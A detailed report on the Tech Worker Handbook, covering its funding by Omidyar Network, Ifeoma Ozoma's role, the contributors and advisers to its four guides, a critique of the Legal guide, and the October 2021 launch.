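# The Tech Worker Handbook: its funding, authors, 2021 launch and upkeep

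## Why the Handbook was made and who paid for it

The Tech Worker Handbook is a free website for tech workers deciding whether to speak out about wrongdoing at their employer. Its four guides are called Legal, Media, Security and Stories. Ifeoma Ozoma, who had publicly accused her former employer, Pinterest, of discrimination, launched it on 6 October 2021. She produced it through her consulting firm, Earthseed, and outside specialists wrote the guides. The money came from Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Pam Omidyar set up in 2004.

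A whistleblower discloses wrongdoing at an organisation, internally or to outsiders, in the public interest. On the Handbook's home page, *Preparedness is Power*, Ozoma defines whistleblowing more loosely, as speaking up "in order to improve a situation for others". Many tech workers who consider it have already signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits what they may say about their employer. In the summer of 2021 Business Insider reviewed 36 NDAs from major tech companies and found that the wording was often broad enough to stop an employee from saying almost anything about the workplace. Its article *The woman who went public about Pinterest's workplace problems created a handbook* (2021) reports that more than two-thirds of the employees who supplied the documents were unsure what the contracts forbade, or whether sharing them was itself a breach. Those employees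 had chosen to talk to a journalist, so the figure does not carry over to tech workers in general.

### Ozoma and Earthseed

Ozoma worked on public policy at Google, Facebook and Pinterest. Her work included dealing with lawmakers in the United States and abroad and developing content safety policy, according to her biography in the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *TEC Talks* (2021). In 2020 she left Pinterest and went public with allegations of racism, sexism and unequal pay there. By her own account, she lost her job and her health insurance.

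Ozoma then began receiving messages. She told Hendrix, in *How to Build a Slingshot to Take on Big Tech Goliaths* (2021), that she had probably received thousands in a year and a half, by LinkedIn, email, Twitter, Instagram and text. Many came from outside the tech industry, from doctors, lawyers and government employees. Reporters also wanted help, because their sources kept asking for advice that a reporter cannot properly give. Ozoma said that none of the information people needed was new, but it was "not in one place". She assumed that for everyone who wrote to her, many more did not feel able to.

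The home page also argues that workers have fewer resources than their employers. A large employer has legal, press and security departments and can hire more help when it feels threatened. It also gives new staff a handbook containing what it wants them to know. A worker with a complaint usually relies on colleagues' private warnings and whatever a search engine turns up. Ozoma responded by creating a reference work for anyone who does work for a tech company, counting warehouse staff, cooks and content moderators equally with engineers.

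Earthseed, the firm behind the Handbook, is a consultancy, not a charity. Ozoma founded it after leaving Pinterest and ran all her work through it. According to the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center, that work in early 2021 included advising a United Nations agency on coronavirus vaccine messaging and sitting on the jury of a Google News Initiative fund to counter vaccine misinformation.

It also included a bill, California's Silenced No More Act, which lets workers in the state talk about harassment or discrimination they have faced on the job even if they have signed an NDA. An earlier California law had covered only sex discrimination, sexual harassment and assault, so a worker like Ozoma, who had complaints about both race and sex discrimination, was protected only when she talked about the latter. The new Act extended the protection to every form of workplace discrimination that California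 law recognises, including discrimination based on race, religion, disability, sexual orientation, and age for workers 40 and over. State Senator Connie Leyva wrote it. Earthseed co-sponsored it with the California Employment Lawyers Association and Equal Rights Advocates. In California, a co-sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs a bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act in October 2021, within days of the Handbook's launch, and it took effect on 1 January 2022.

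The Act applies only within the state, so Ozoma next turned to shareholders. Earthseed worked with two shareholder advocacy groups, Open MIC and Whistle Stop Capital, to press tech companies to give the same protection to all their workers worldwide. They argued that investors have a financial interest in hearing about wrongdoing at companies they own. By November 2021 Twilio and Expensify had agreed. Apple had refused, and Ozoma's side had filed a shareholder resolution against it, Hendrix reported.

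The Handbook was still needed after the Act and the campaign, which both dealt with harassment and discrimination against workers. A worker alarmed by how a company treated its users' data had a different legal problem, and workers with either kind of complaint still had to find a lawyer, choose a reporter and keep their documents safe.

### The plan of February 2021

Omidyar Network had been funding what it called the responsible tech worker since 2018. Sarah Drinkwater, then its director for responsible technology, and Aniyia Williams, a principal on the same team, explained the reasoning in *Our year in responsible tech* in early 2021. They argued that chief executives answer to shareholders and will not regulate themselves, so pressure has to come from the people they employ. They also reported that during 2020 Ozoma had "joined our team as an advisor" on how to make whistleblowing easier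 for tech workers. This fits Ozoma's statement in November 2021 that she had been working on the Handbook for more than a year.

The two of them hosted an online event to discuss Ozoma's plan on 9 February 2021, the day after Leyva introduced the Silenced No More bill. The slides, published as Omidyar Network's *Tech Whistleblowing* (2021), begin by defining the scope. A tech whistleblower could be any worker in the industry, technical or not. The wrongdoing could be internal, such as abuse of employees, or external, such as violations of privacy or human rights. The slides mainly cover civil legal risks, typically an employer enforcing an NDA, and exclude prosecution under the Espionage Act or computer-crime laws. The advice would initially apply to the United States, though anyone in the world could read it.

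The plan then split into two tracks, resource guides and relief funds. For three of the guides, Ozoma had written a total of 21 questions for the authors to answer.

The legal guide had seven questions, in the order a worker would face them: why a lawyer matters, when to bring one in, whom to approach, how to make contact safely, what to prepare for the first conversation, what to ask to judge the lawyer, and how to negotiate fees. The answer to the last also explained contingency agreements, under which the lawyer takes a share of any winnings and the client pays no fee up front.

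Nine questions, the largest share, went to the media guide. Some are about terms that reporters use daily and other people misunderstand, including what it means to be a source, what anonymity means, and whether a newspaper can guarantee it. Others are about judgement: how to choose an outlet, what lines a reporter may not cross, and how to handle the requests that arrive after a story runs. One is whether a whistleblower is safer from retaliation after going public, which has no general answer. The last is where to get free or cheap media training, along with what media training is.

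The slide for the security guide, titled "Information & Physical Security", listed five questions: how a worker can document events safely, what to do if the only available device belongs to the company, how companies monitor their devices and networks, what people should do if their own phone has the employer's monitoring software on it, and how a source can protect their identity online when the story comes out. None was specifically about physical safety, although the finished guide has a separate contributor for it.

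Ozoma's reason for the stories guide was that a "code of silence" persists partly because so few workers tell their stories. The guide started from an existing series by the Whistleblowing International Network, a network of non-profits that support whistleblowers, rather than from a set of questions.

The list is a good way to commission work from several outside authors. It asks what a frightened beginner would ask, in the order the questions would come up, and a finished guide can be checked against it. It is weaker on what happens after disclosure, since nearly every question except those about press requests and online identity concerns preparation. Loss of income, health cover and emotional strain belonged to the second track.

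According to a slide on distribution, the guides were to go out through unions, looser groups for collective action, and the informal online spaces where tech employees gather. Wide circulation would show that they were not secret documents for people who had already decided to blow the whistle. It would also protect those who had, because opening a widely shared page reveals little about a worker. The same slide contains a rule about trust: "funding and all contributions must be clearly stated".

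### What became of the relief funds

The second track would have given money to people who had lost their jobs over whistleblowing and needed physical or mental health care. Physical health grants would have gone towards insurance premiums, the patient's share of medical bills, and COBRA payments. COBRA is the US law that lets people stay on a former employer's health plan if they pay for it themselves, which is expensive. For mental health, the track would have given grants to individuals and supported organisations willing to provide therapy. A further strand would have helped to start support groups. These plans were "still being scoped out at Omidyar Network".

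There is no sign that Omidyar Network ever opened such a fund. The first track became the Handbook, and the second seems to have ended at the planning stage.

The closest match to the planned relief funds is the Solidarity Fund, which Omidyar Network helped to launch in 2020, before the plan. The non-profit Coworker.org runs it with Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google employee who put in the first $100,000. Omidyar Network gave $350,000 towards the start-up costs, according to Vanian (2022), *Big Tech workers at their breaking point are using a new arsenal*. By January 2022 the fund had paid $2,500 each to 56 people, $140,000 in total. Ozoma's slides date the Solidarity Fund to 2020 and link to it separately, so the relief funds under study in February 2021 must have been additional.

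The funds also have different purposes. Applicants to the Solidarity Fund must show that they are helping colleagues organise or campaigning for workers' rights in the industry. Its flat $2,500 grant can help with legal fees, such as those of a whistleblower who sues after losing a job, but would not pay for a family's health insurance for long. Vanian counted two other funds for tech activists at that time, neither for whistleblowers' health care: one for Apple and Netflix workers, also from Coworker.org, and a strike fund at the games company Activision Blizzard.

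Workers therefore still had to cover the costs themselves. When Hendrix asked Ozoma in November 2021 for her first piece of legal advice, Ozoma told listeners to decide on their goals and how much risk they could tolerate, and then to work out whether they could afford to be without a job, pay for their own health insurance and possibly pay a lawyer. The relief funds would have helped with expenses like these.

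### Omidyar Network's money

Omidyar Network's funding of the Handbook is well documented. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Contributors* lists it under "Funder". The Signals Network, the whistleblower-support non-profit that compiled the Legal guide, called the project "an initiative funded by Omidyar Network" in *Launch of The Tech Worker Handbook*, and Axios reported the same on launch day in *Tech whistleblower launches site for tech whistleblowers*. Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center had described Ozoma's whistleblower project in almost the same words for an event on 3 March 2021, so the funding was settled at least seven months before the launch. Only Business Insider traced the money to a "tech accountability fund" at Omidyar Network. That phrase may be the reporter's description, since Drinkwater and Williams called their programme Responsible Technology.

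Most of these statements probably originated with Ozoma and her partners, so four or five of them are not much stronger evidence than one. Omidyar Network, the funder, provides better evidence because it took Ozoma on as an adviser and presented her plan under its own name.

None of these sources gives an amount, a recipient or a date of payment. Neither Earthseed nor the Handbook is on Omidyar Network's published list of current investments, which runs to March 2024. This is only weak evidence that Omidyar Network didn't fund them, because the list has no approvals between 26 December 2019 and 14 December 2021, and Ozoma planned and launched the Handbook within that period. Omidyar Network keeps older awards on a separate list of prior grants.

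Tax filings may not show the payment either, because Omidyar Network consists of a charitable foundation and a limited liability company (LLC). The foundation makes grants to non-profits, while the LLC can put money into businesses and into non-profits that are not public charities, according to Omidyar Network's *Who We Are*. A US private foundation must file a public return each year that itemises its grants. The LLC does not have to, and the returns and audited accounts in Omidyar Network's *Financials* cover only the foundation. Since Earthseed was a consulting firm, the LLC would have been the natural payer, and the foundation's return would not list a payment from it.

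The foundation could have paid Earthseed too, with more paperwork. When a private foundation gives a grant to an organization that is not a charity, it generally has to monitor how the recipient spends the money and report on it to the tax authorities, a duty called "expenditure responsibility". The foundation's return for 2022, which Omidyar Network (2025) published, includes questions about such grants and about grants to individuals. A grant to Earthseed in 2020 or 2021 should therefore appear in the return for that year.

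But the money may not have been a grant. Ozoma was an adviser to the team, and advisers usually receive fees. Related companies, among them Omidyar Network Services LLC, do much of the foundation's work and donate their services to it. The foundation then records the estimated value in its accounts, according to Omidyar Network's *Financial Statements* (2026). Contributed services and in-kind gifts came to $12.1 million in 2025 and $45.5 million in 2019, the closest available year to the Handbook's launch (Omidyar Network, 2020). These totals are not broken down by consultant, so a consultant's fee could not be identified in them, even if the foundation recorded it.

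Money for the Handbook could also have passed through a charity that hosted the project, or gone straight to the non-profits that wrote parts of it. A search for "Earthseed" would miss both kinds of payment. Funders often pay charities that host other people's projects, and Omidyar Network does so regularly; its current list includes entries such as "AI Now, a project of Aspiration".

The first place to look for the figure is the list of prior grants, followed by the foundation's tax returns for 2020 and 2021. If the returns don't list the payment, that would suggest the LLC made it and wouldn't be a reason to doubt the funding.

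The missing funding amount is the most serious gap for someone planning a similar handbook, because it leaves them no budget to copy. The labour is better documented and included more than a year of Ozoma's time, five outside contributors, a designer and a copy editor. It is unknown whether all of them were paid. The Handbook names those involved clearly, but its poor disclosure of money falls short of Ozoma's own rule that funding and contributions be clearly stated.

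### How close the funder was

On the home page Ozoma thanks "people like Sarah Drinkwater and Aniyia Williams" for championing the work and for the time and respect to do it "honestly and independently". Omidyar Network's current policy is that organisations receiving its grants fully control their programmes and public statements. Neither is strong evidence that the Handbook was independent, since grantees rarely criticise their funders in print and the policy covers grants to organisations, whereas Ozoma was also advising the funder's own team. The Handbook's content is a better test. Omidyar Network openly sided with tech workers in these years. In January 2021 Drinkwater and Tracy Williams declared solidarity with workers organising at Amazon and Google in *Omidyar Network applauds tech employees who are demanding a voice through unionization* (2021). The Handbook shares that sympathy,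 but its home page states that it is not a call to blow the whistle and that each person should weigh the risks first, so it is not a recruiting tool.

After the Handbook's launch, Omidyar Network reused the name of The Tech We Want, the event series in which Ozoma had presented her plan, for a four-year, $8 million programme under Aniyia Williams. Ozoma was one of the programme's first 15 "Luminaries", for 2022–2023. Omidyar Network cited the Handbook among her credentials but did not mention having paid for it. At least six of the other fourteen led organisations that Omidyar Network had already funded, including Ellen Pao of Project Include and Coraline Ada Ehmke of the Organization for Ethical Source. Ozoma's selection therefore looks like a funder's continuing investment in people it knew, and should not count as an outside judgement on the Handbook's quality.

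## Who wrote the four guides and who advised them

The Tech Worker Handbook's Contributors page credits the four guides to two non-profits, a media firm, a security consultancy and an individual security researcher. The media firm, which takes workers' stories to journalists, wrote the Media guide. Practising lawyers advised on the Legal guide but did not write it.

### The authors

The Signals Network compiled the Legal guide. In September 2021 it was supporting about three dozen whistleblowers in the United States and Europe who had given information to the press. The guide's opening page, *Legal*, introduces two of the organisation's staff. Delphine Halgand-Mishra, the executive director, had spent six years as North America director of Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation. Ben Grazda, the project manager, had worked for humanitarian organisations in Kenya, Nigeria,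 Iraq and Syria and for two US Senate committees. Neither biography mentions practising law, so the guide's accuracy depends heavily on the people the two consulted.

Lioness wrote the Media guide. Its founder, Ariella Steinhorn, had led communications work for Uber and other companies, so she knew how employers handle the press. Its president, Amber Scorah, is an author whose articles have appeared in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. They write in *Media* that the firm has worked with hundreds of sources. Lioness describes itself as a storytelling platform, while Business Insider called it a PR firm. Because its work is getting stories published, it has a professional stake in whether readers who are still deciding go to the press. Ozoma's brief partly offsets this. She told Hendrix that she wanted Lioness to set out a worker's options, because people new to the press often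 think they must answer every question on the record.

Matt Mitchell and Dione "Dee" Neely wrote the Security guide. Mitchell, a hacker and security researcher, covered information security. He founded CryptoHarlem, which teaches basic encryption tools in Upper Manhattan, and had been a data journalist at the *New York Times*, according to the Ford Foundation's *Matt Mitchell*. Neely covered physical security. She had served in the US Secret Service for more than 28 years and was chief security strategist at Elite Strategy Global, a consultancy in the Washington area.

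Mitchell and Neely take different attitudes to employers. Mitchell, in *Security*, warns that a company can use its investigators against a worker who complains to human resources, management or the press. Neely, in the introduction to her half of the guide, hopes to encourage whistleblowers to report incidents to "the appropriate manager or security professional". She is writing about threats and harassment, which security staff often handle, but a whistleblower's manager may be responsible for them. She discloses that her procedures come from a law-enforcement perspective.

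Elite Strategy Global's entry on the Contributors page also advertises the firm's skill in the "removal of insider threats". Companies often apply the term "insider threats" to employees who leak. A firm with that experience knows how employers look for leakers, but a worker should still find out who its usual clients are before calling.

The Whistleblowing International Network (WIN) produced *Stories*, which introduces Anna Myers, WIN's founder and executive director, and Verity Loughlin, its communication officer, who has a background in podcasting. Myers, who worked on the guide, is a lawyer with more than 20 years in the field, including eight as deputy director of Public Concern at Work, a British whistleblowing charity. She is the only person described as a lawyer in the biographies on the guides' opening pages, though *Stories* contains the least law of the four guides.

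WIN helped two whistleblowers write accounts in their own words. Clarissa Redwine helped organise a union at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter, which fired her in 2019, and she made the firing public on Twitter. Thomas le Bonniec took a job in Ireland with an Apple subcontractor that year and later exposed how Apple handled recordings from its voice assistant Siri, which he calls a "mass surveillance operation". These are personal accounts, and Kickstarter's side appears only as Redwine reports it. Le Bonniec's case took place outside the United States, and the Legal guide mainly covers US law.

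Two further credits cover the whole site. Jason Lorne Giles designed the branding, and Sienna Latham copy-edited the text.

### How The Signals Network made the Legal guide

The Legal guide is based on interviews. In its launch notice, The Signals Network reported spending months talking to tech whistleblowers and leading lawyers. The guide thanks 17 people for "speaking to us and reviewing this section". It does not list interviewees and reviewers separately, so readers cannot tell whether all 17 read the text or which lawyer checked which passage.

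*The Tech Worker Handbook*, the Signals Network's PDF edition of the guide, lists fifteen lessons, each a quotation from an interviewee. Ozoma supplied five of them and Tom Devine, a whistleblower lawyer, supplied three.

Much of the rest comes from books, so the guide's own word, "compiled", is more accurate than "wrote". The explanation of how to pay a lawyer is from *The Corporate Whistleblower's Survival Guide* (2011), which Devine wrote with Tarek Maassarani. Twelve steps for a case under the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the federal government, come from a 2017 handbook by Stephen Kohn, another adviser. Tips on photographing documents are from Tim Schwartz's *A Public Service* (2019).

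### The advisers

The Tech Worker Handbook's *Acknowledgments* has biographies of 14 of the 17 people and groups them as lawyers, whistleblowers and organisers.

Seven are lawyers:

- **Tom Devine** had worked since 1979 at the Government Accountability Project, a non-profit that defends whistleblowers, and had helped more than 7,000 of them, formally or informally.
- **Stephen Kohn** had been winning whistleblower cases since 1984 and had helped to draft several US whistleblower laws.
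- **Mary Inman** and **Leah Judge**, of the law firm Constantine Cannon, represent people who report fraud to the government and may receive a share of the money it recovers.
- **Peter Rukin** is a Californian employment lawyer.
- **Ben Wizner**, of the American Civil Liberties Union, had been the main legal adviser to Edward Snowden, the National Security Agency whistleblower, since 2013.
- **Ashley Kissinger** is a media lawyer who represents media companies and journalists, so she knows source protection from the publisher's side.

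Ozoma is one of the five whistleblowers. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung had exposed faulty blood testing at the start-up Theranos. Jack Poulson had resigned from Google's AI division in protest at what he considered a retreat on human rights. Meredith Whittaker had been a central organiser of the Google Walkout, a mass staff protest, and was faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University. The Theranos cases are only a partial model for other tech workers, because Shultz could take his concerns to public health regulators, while someone worried about a recommendation algorithm may have no equivalent regulator.

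The organisers are Daniel Gross, who co-founded a union of Starbucks workers, and Wes McEnany of CODE-CWA, a campaign to unionise tech and games workers. McEnany had also helped launch the Alphabet Workers Union at Google's parent company. Three people thanked in the guide have no biography on the page: the Cambridge Analytica whistleblower Christopher Wylie, the campaigner William Fitzgerald, and Nick Hanlon, also of CODE-CWA.

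The choice of advisers probably affected what the guide covers. Inman, Judge and Kohn all work on government reward programmes, and the guide has long tables and timelines about these. None of the biographies mentions immigration law, and the glossary entry on visas is a single question about whether whistleblowing could affect the reader's status. This gap is serious because many tech workers rely on their employer for a visa. The guide still presents large rewards as unlikely, quoting Devine and Maassarani's comparison of the odds to "winning the lottery" and a warning from Constantine Cannon's own website that large recoveries are the exception.

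Some advisers also had ties to the authors. Shultz and Wizner sat on The Signals Network's board of advisers, and Devine was a WIN trustee, so their review was less independent than an outsider's would have been. One of the fifteen lessons, Shultz's wish that The Signals Network had existed in 2014, is really an endorsement.

The Contributors page also lists three whistleblowers who spoke to Lioness for the Media guide: Chris Smalls, a former Amazon warehouse worker; Brittany Kaiser, formerly of Cambridge Analytica; and Chelsey Glasson, who had worked at Google. Glasson suggested naming everyone who had shared a story or a quotation.

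### What reporters supplied

The guides quote reporters' published work but credit no working reporter as an author. The Legal guide's page *Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)* has four passages by Matt Drange of Business Insider, mostly from the review of 36 NDAs. One describes a 2020 poll by Blind, an anonymous message board, in which nearly 40% of tech workers who reported signing NDAs thought they could not discuss "injustices in the workplace". Drange adds that in many states they could. The poll covered Blind's own users, so the percentage is only a rough guide to the industry, but a handbook can correct the misunderstanding.

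The borrowing also makes Business Insider a poor independent judge of the Handbook. Its article on the launch mentioned that the Handbook cited Business Insider's NDA investigation, which the article twice called "groundbreaking", and it ended with Drange's contact details.

### Where the credits conflict

Constantine Cannon's *2021 Whistleblower of the Year Candidate*, a post nominating Ozoma for the firm's own award, states that she wrote the Handbook "in partnership with experts including" Inman and Judge. The Handbook's pages do not support this. Ozoma promises on the home page that everyone who contributed "substantively" is listed, and the Contributors page names neither the firm nor its lawyers. Besides giving interviews, the firm supplied one tool, a timeline of the reward programmes that the Legal guide credits to Constantine Cannon. The guide also lists the firm among the Handbook's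 "Partners". Inman and Judge were advisers, and the post overstates their role by presenting them as co-authors.

The Whistleblowing International Network (WIN) gave two different accounts of who wrote the Legal guide. Its online library entry for the guide, *US Tech Worker's Handbook* (2021), names Ozoma as the writer and The Signals Network as the publisher. WIN's *Tech Worker Handbook Launch* (2021) says The Signals Network created the guide, as does the guide itself. The library entry may be a cataloguing mistake, since the PDF opens with an introduction signed by Ozoma. The Signals Network's *Tech Whistleblowing Guides* later called her the Handbook's "visionary and lead designer", which describes her role better.

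The launch notices from WIN and The Signals Network both mention Mitchell but not Elite Strategy Global. The Handbook confirms the firm's involvement, as its Contributors page credits the firm and its Security guide names Neely as an author. The firm may have joined after the February 2021 plan, which had no question specifically on physical safety, and the partners could have drafted their announcements from an older list.

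Sources also differ on Mitchell's affiliation, and the safest reading is that he wrote the Security guide as an individual. The Signals Network called him "Matt Mitchell of the Ford Foundation", which could suggest that a second large foundation backed the Handbook. He did have a post there, and GIJN, a network of investigative journalism organisations, described him in a biography for its 2021 conference as a tech fellow working with two of the foundation's teams. But the Contributors page does not mention the foundation, and CryptoHarlem's *Get Involved* claims the contribution for CryptoHarlem. A note in the Security guide states that the views are the author's alone and "not those of his employers".

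### Specialists instead of a single voice

Few people could have written all four guides well, because encryption, press rules and employment law are separate fields. These authors had also worked with people in the reader's position. Because the guides have different authors, their advice sometimes differs. Ozoma acknowledges this on the home page and explains that "no worker's journey is the same".

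For example, Redwine writes in the Stories guide that recordings of meetings with management were "essential" to the complaints she and her colleagues made to the federal labour board. The Legal guide warns that secret recording can be a crime in some states and that a worker should ideally ask a lawyer first. Redwine was in New York, where one participant may record without the others' consent, and she tells the reader so. Someone in California who copied her without reading the Legal guide could break the law.

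Other disagreements are matters of judgement, and the guide is better for including them. In the fifteen lessons, Devine advises staying "under the radar" at the company for as long as possible. Ozoma found that going on the record was her best protection, because any retaliation would be public too. A single author would probably have given only one of these views, which would have been wrong for some readers.

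Varied experience does not excuse factual inconsistency, though. The Legal guide's section on the press lists fifteen states that always or sometimes require everyone's consent to a recording. Its glossary lists eleven that generally do, leaving out Connecticut, Michigan, Oregon and Vermont. The two lists are compatible as worded, but a worker in Oregon who checked only the glossary could wrongly conclude that recording there never requires everyone's consent. Anyone commissioning a similar handbook from several authors needs an editor who checks facts across all the parts, as well as a copy editor.

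### The contributors as a contact list

The contributors are also meant to be a point of contact for readers. The Contributors page says the main reasons for creating the Handbook were to make resources easier to reach and to highlight the people and organisations that support workers. It invites readers to treat the page as "your contact list" and says that having a knowledgeable team matters much more than understanding the terminology. Ozoma told Hendrix that workers who want individual help should go to the contributors first.

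This is useful to a worker who knows nobody in the field, and a specialist's name is likely to stay useful for longer than a page of advice. It is also free promotion. The organisations' entries read like their own publicity, and Elite Strategy Global's even includes its slogan. Neither the home page nor the Contributors page explains how Ozoma chose the organisations or whether they charge. A referral can be worth a lot to a lawyer, who may take 30 to 40% of a government reward, according to the Legal guide.

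The Legal guide reduces the problem by also referring readers to outside sources, including the National Employment Lawyers Association, state and county bar associations, and the membership directory of Taxpayers Against Fraud. It also gives readers questions for choosing a lawyer, about experience with similar cases, conflicts of interest and fees, most of which they could also ask the Handbook's own contributors.

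## The website and its launch on 6 October 2021

The Tech Worker Handbook is an open website. Its home page has a letter from Ozoma, a short introduction to each of the four guides, and links to the guides and the Contributors page. The Signals Network divided the Legal guide into short pages on single subjects, such as lawyers or NDAs, and added templates for readers to fill in. It also published the full guide as a 93-page PDF.

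### Inside the Legal guide

The PDF starts with the decision to speak out. It then covers the people who might help, such as relatives, lawyers, reporters and regulators, followed by the law on NDAs, rewards, retaliation and evidence. Nearly half the pages are reference material, including a glossary and the templates.

The personal assessment has 51 questions, which the PDF prints twice. Early ones are about the reader's aims, such as whether they could accept a disclosure that changed nothing. Nineteen are about whether to stay anonymous or go public, and these are the most searching. One is whether the reader would feel justified in being evasive if their boss brought up the leak. The assessment has no score, and The Signals Network tells readers that they don't need to answer yes to every question before speaking out. Readers who answer no to many of them have to judge, alone or with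 a lawyer, whether that is reason enough to stop.

Several of the questions concern money, but the budget template goes into much more detail. The reader enters each monthly cost and the number of months it will last, then compares the total with savings and likely income for each of three years. In the completed sample, an imaginary whistleblower with $18,000 in savings finds work in the first year but is still $135,430 short at the end of the third. The whole deficit comes from a $192,000 legal bill in a single month, a figure given by a lawyer The Signals Network spoke to. Without that bill, the same person would finish $56,570 ahead. The sample also leaves health insurance at zero, although Ozoma lost hers. It would help if anyone reusing the template added a more typical case.

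The table of whistleblowing options compares ten routes. Eight are government programmes or laws, and the other two are the media and civil society groups. For most routes, the table gives the likely duration, the chance of staying anonymous, and whether it would breach an NDA. A tip to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, takes 3 to 10 years and does not breach an NDA, while a press story takes weeks or months and usually breaches one. Someone who has filed a False Claims Act case cannot discuss it with a journalist while the court keeps it secret, but someone who has already talked to a journalist can still file.

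The table has no row for discrimination complaints like Ozoma's, or for the federal labour board that Redwine and her colleagues used. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles discrimination, appears only in a list of websites near the end. The table is therefore more useful to a worker who has found fraud than to one whose company has mistreated them.

### The choices behind the format

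Ozoma could have kept answering messages one at a time, but a public page reaches people who would never write to a stranger about their employer, and reporters can pass it to sources they are not free to advise. However, she cannot ask its readers follow-up questions, and reading it does not create attorney–client privilege, which keeps a client's conversations with a lawyer confidential. Employers can read it too. The Legal guide quotes a suggestion that workers "misfile" records the company might destroy, so that investigators can find them later, and corporate security teams can now look for such records.

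Ozoma wanted every kind of tech worker to be able to use the Handbook, so most of it is plain text. Much of the glossary suits that aim. The entry for "Rent", for example, is a single question about how the reader will pay it after losing a job. Other parts suit it less well. The advice on evidence is mostly about emails, files and log-ins, which a custodian may never handle. The options table misprints "tort suits", which are claims for damages, as "tory suits". The double negative in its statement that partnerships with civil society groups "seldom do not lead to commercial benefit" reverses the intended meaning. A lawyer would work out what was meant in both places, but a worker new to the law might not.

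Limiting the handbook to US law was sensible, because even the rules on recording differ between states and a worldwide guide would have been either enormous or vague. But the limit makes the handbook less useful to people outside the country, such as le Bonniec in Ireland. The Legal guide helps them a little. It explains that the SEC can reward a whistleblower who lives abroad, but that the SEC's protection against retaliation may not apply outside the United States. It also has a section on the UK Parliament, whose members can raise a company's conduct in debate without being sued for it. The Signals Network later produced separate UK and Ireland editions, which suggests that the US guide did not meet the need there.

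The Signals Network presents the Legal guide as general information, not legal advice. That description is accurate, since the guide's two staff authors had no stated legal practice and the right answer often depends on the facts of a worker's case. But the disclaimer does not excuse the NDA chapter's overconfident statement that these contracts "are not binding" on information "manifestly in the public interest". The options table warns that giving information to the media usually does breach an NDA, but a worker who read only the chapter could go to a reporter believing that the contract no longer mattered. The table's warning is safer to follow until a lawyer has read the contract.

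Ozoma also insists that the Handbook is not a how-to, a checklist or a call to blow the whistle. Halgand-Mishra similarly told Business Insider, "There's no one recipe to become a safe whistleblower." Ozoma's description fits the Handbook's purpose better than its contents, which include twelve numbered steps for a False Claims Act case. The home page is not wholly neutral either, since Ozoma says there that she hopes the Stories guide will encourage others "to break the silence". Still, the Legal guide devotes so much space to lost jobs, long cases and personal attacks that it would probably put off as many readers as it persuaded.

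### A worker who cannot pay by the hour

Suppose a content moderator believes her employer fired her for complaining about racist treatment, and she cannot afford a lawyer's hourly fees. The February plan's question on fees covers her situation, and The Tech Worker Handbook answers it in some detail on its page about working with lawyers.

She first has to describe the problem in legal terms, because lawyers specialise. She needs an employment lawyer who represents employees, whereas someone reporting fraud to the SEC would want a lawyer who handles reward programmes. She then checks each firm's website to see whether it regularly works on contingency, since a firm that does not is unlikely to make an exception.

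Before contacting a lawyer, she writes a short summary, in bullet points if she likes, of what happened, what she has already done about it and what evidence she has. She should include the facts that hurt her case. She should also say what she wants, because a contingency lawyer is paid out of the client's winnings and can take on a claim for money much more easily than a request for an apology. What she sends stays confidential even if the lawyer turns her down.

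She should ask several lawyers about her chances and the likely award. She also needs to know whether the firm has a conflict of interest or has faced her employer before. The page gives a typical fee of 30 to 40% of the award for employment cases and advises deducting expenses before calculating the lawyer's percentage. If she wins $100,000, with $10,000 in expenses and a 35% fee, the lawyer takes $31,500 and she keeps $58,500. If the lawyer takes 35% of the full award instead, she keeps $55,000.

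The agreement should also state the minimum work the lawyer will do, because a lawyer on contingency has little financial reason to keep working if settlement talks stall. The client should read it as carefully as any other contract. A lawyer can drop a client whose case turns out to be groundless or who does not meet her obligations under the agreement.

This advice would help her but would do much less for a colleague who has lost no money and wants to expose the misuse of customers' data. A lawyer cannot take a case on contingency if it is unlikely to produce a payment, so the colleague's remaining options on the page are hourly fees, a flat fee or free representation. The page does not explain how to get free representation. The wider Legal guide mentions that some unions pay legal costs and lists WHISPeR, a programme offering affordable legal help to whistleblowers in national security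 and human rights, but many tech workers would qualify for neither.

Reward programmes are not a dependable way round the problem. The SEC received more than 6,900 tips in 2020 and gave awards to 39 people. Most of the awards were for tips from earlier years, so the two numbers do not give an exact success rate, but the chance of an award is clearly low.

### The seven legal questions

The published guide answers all seven legal questions in Omidyar Network's slides, though not all in one place.

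| Question in the plan | Answer in the Legal guide | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Why work with a lawyer? | To understand the consequences, choose a safe channel and head off retaliation | Lawyers page |
| When should a worker bring one in? | As soon as possible, ideally before reporting anything inside the company | Fifteen lessons; reward timelines |
| Which lawyers should a worker approach? | Six types of lawyer, with directories and referral groups | Lawyers page |
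| How can a worker make contact safely? | On a personal device, with encrypted services such as Signal or ProtonMail | Fifteen lessons; assessment; glossary |
| What should a worker prepare? | A written summary, a timeline and the evidence | Lawyers page |
| What should a worker ask? | Thirteen suggested questions, including on conflicts, experience and fees | Lawyers page |
| How do fees and contingency work? | Hourly, flat and contingency fees compared, with typical percentages | Lawyers page |

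The answer on whom to approach is the least complete because it does not list recommended lawyers. Devine says there is "no easy roster", since each worker needs a different kind of lawyer. The answer on fees describes the options better than it explains how to negotiate them.

The more serious weakness is where the advice on timing and safe contact appears. A worker who read only the lawyers page would learn how to write a good summary, but not that she should avoid sending it from a company laptop. The glossary could also confuse readers. Inman explains there that a direct message on Twitter can be private enough for attorney–client privilege, but that doesn't make it secure. In 2021 those messages lacked the end-to-end encryption that Signal offers. A similar site would do better to put advice on safe contact at the top of its page about lawyers.

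### Launch week

Ozoma launched the site on Wednesday 6 October 2021, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022). Two days earlier, Facebook's services had gone down around the world for about six hours, shortly after Frances Haugen, a former employee, made damaging disclosures about the company. Haugen testified to a Senate committee for three and a half hours the day before the launch. By Friday Ozoma was celebrating on Twitter because California's governor had signed the Silenced No More Act.

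The timing was mostly luck. Ozoma told Hendrix that she had already been working on the handbook for more than a year when Haugen appeared. She could still have picked the exact day once Haugen was in the news, but nothing indicates that she did.

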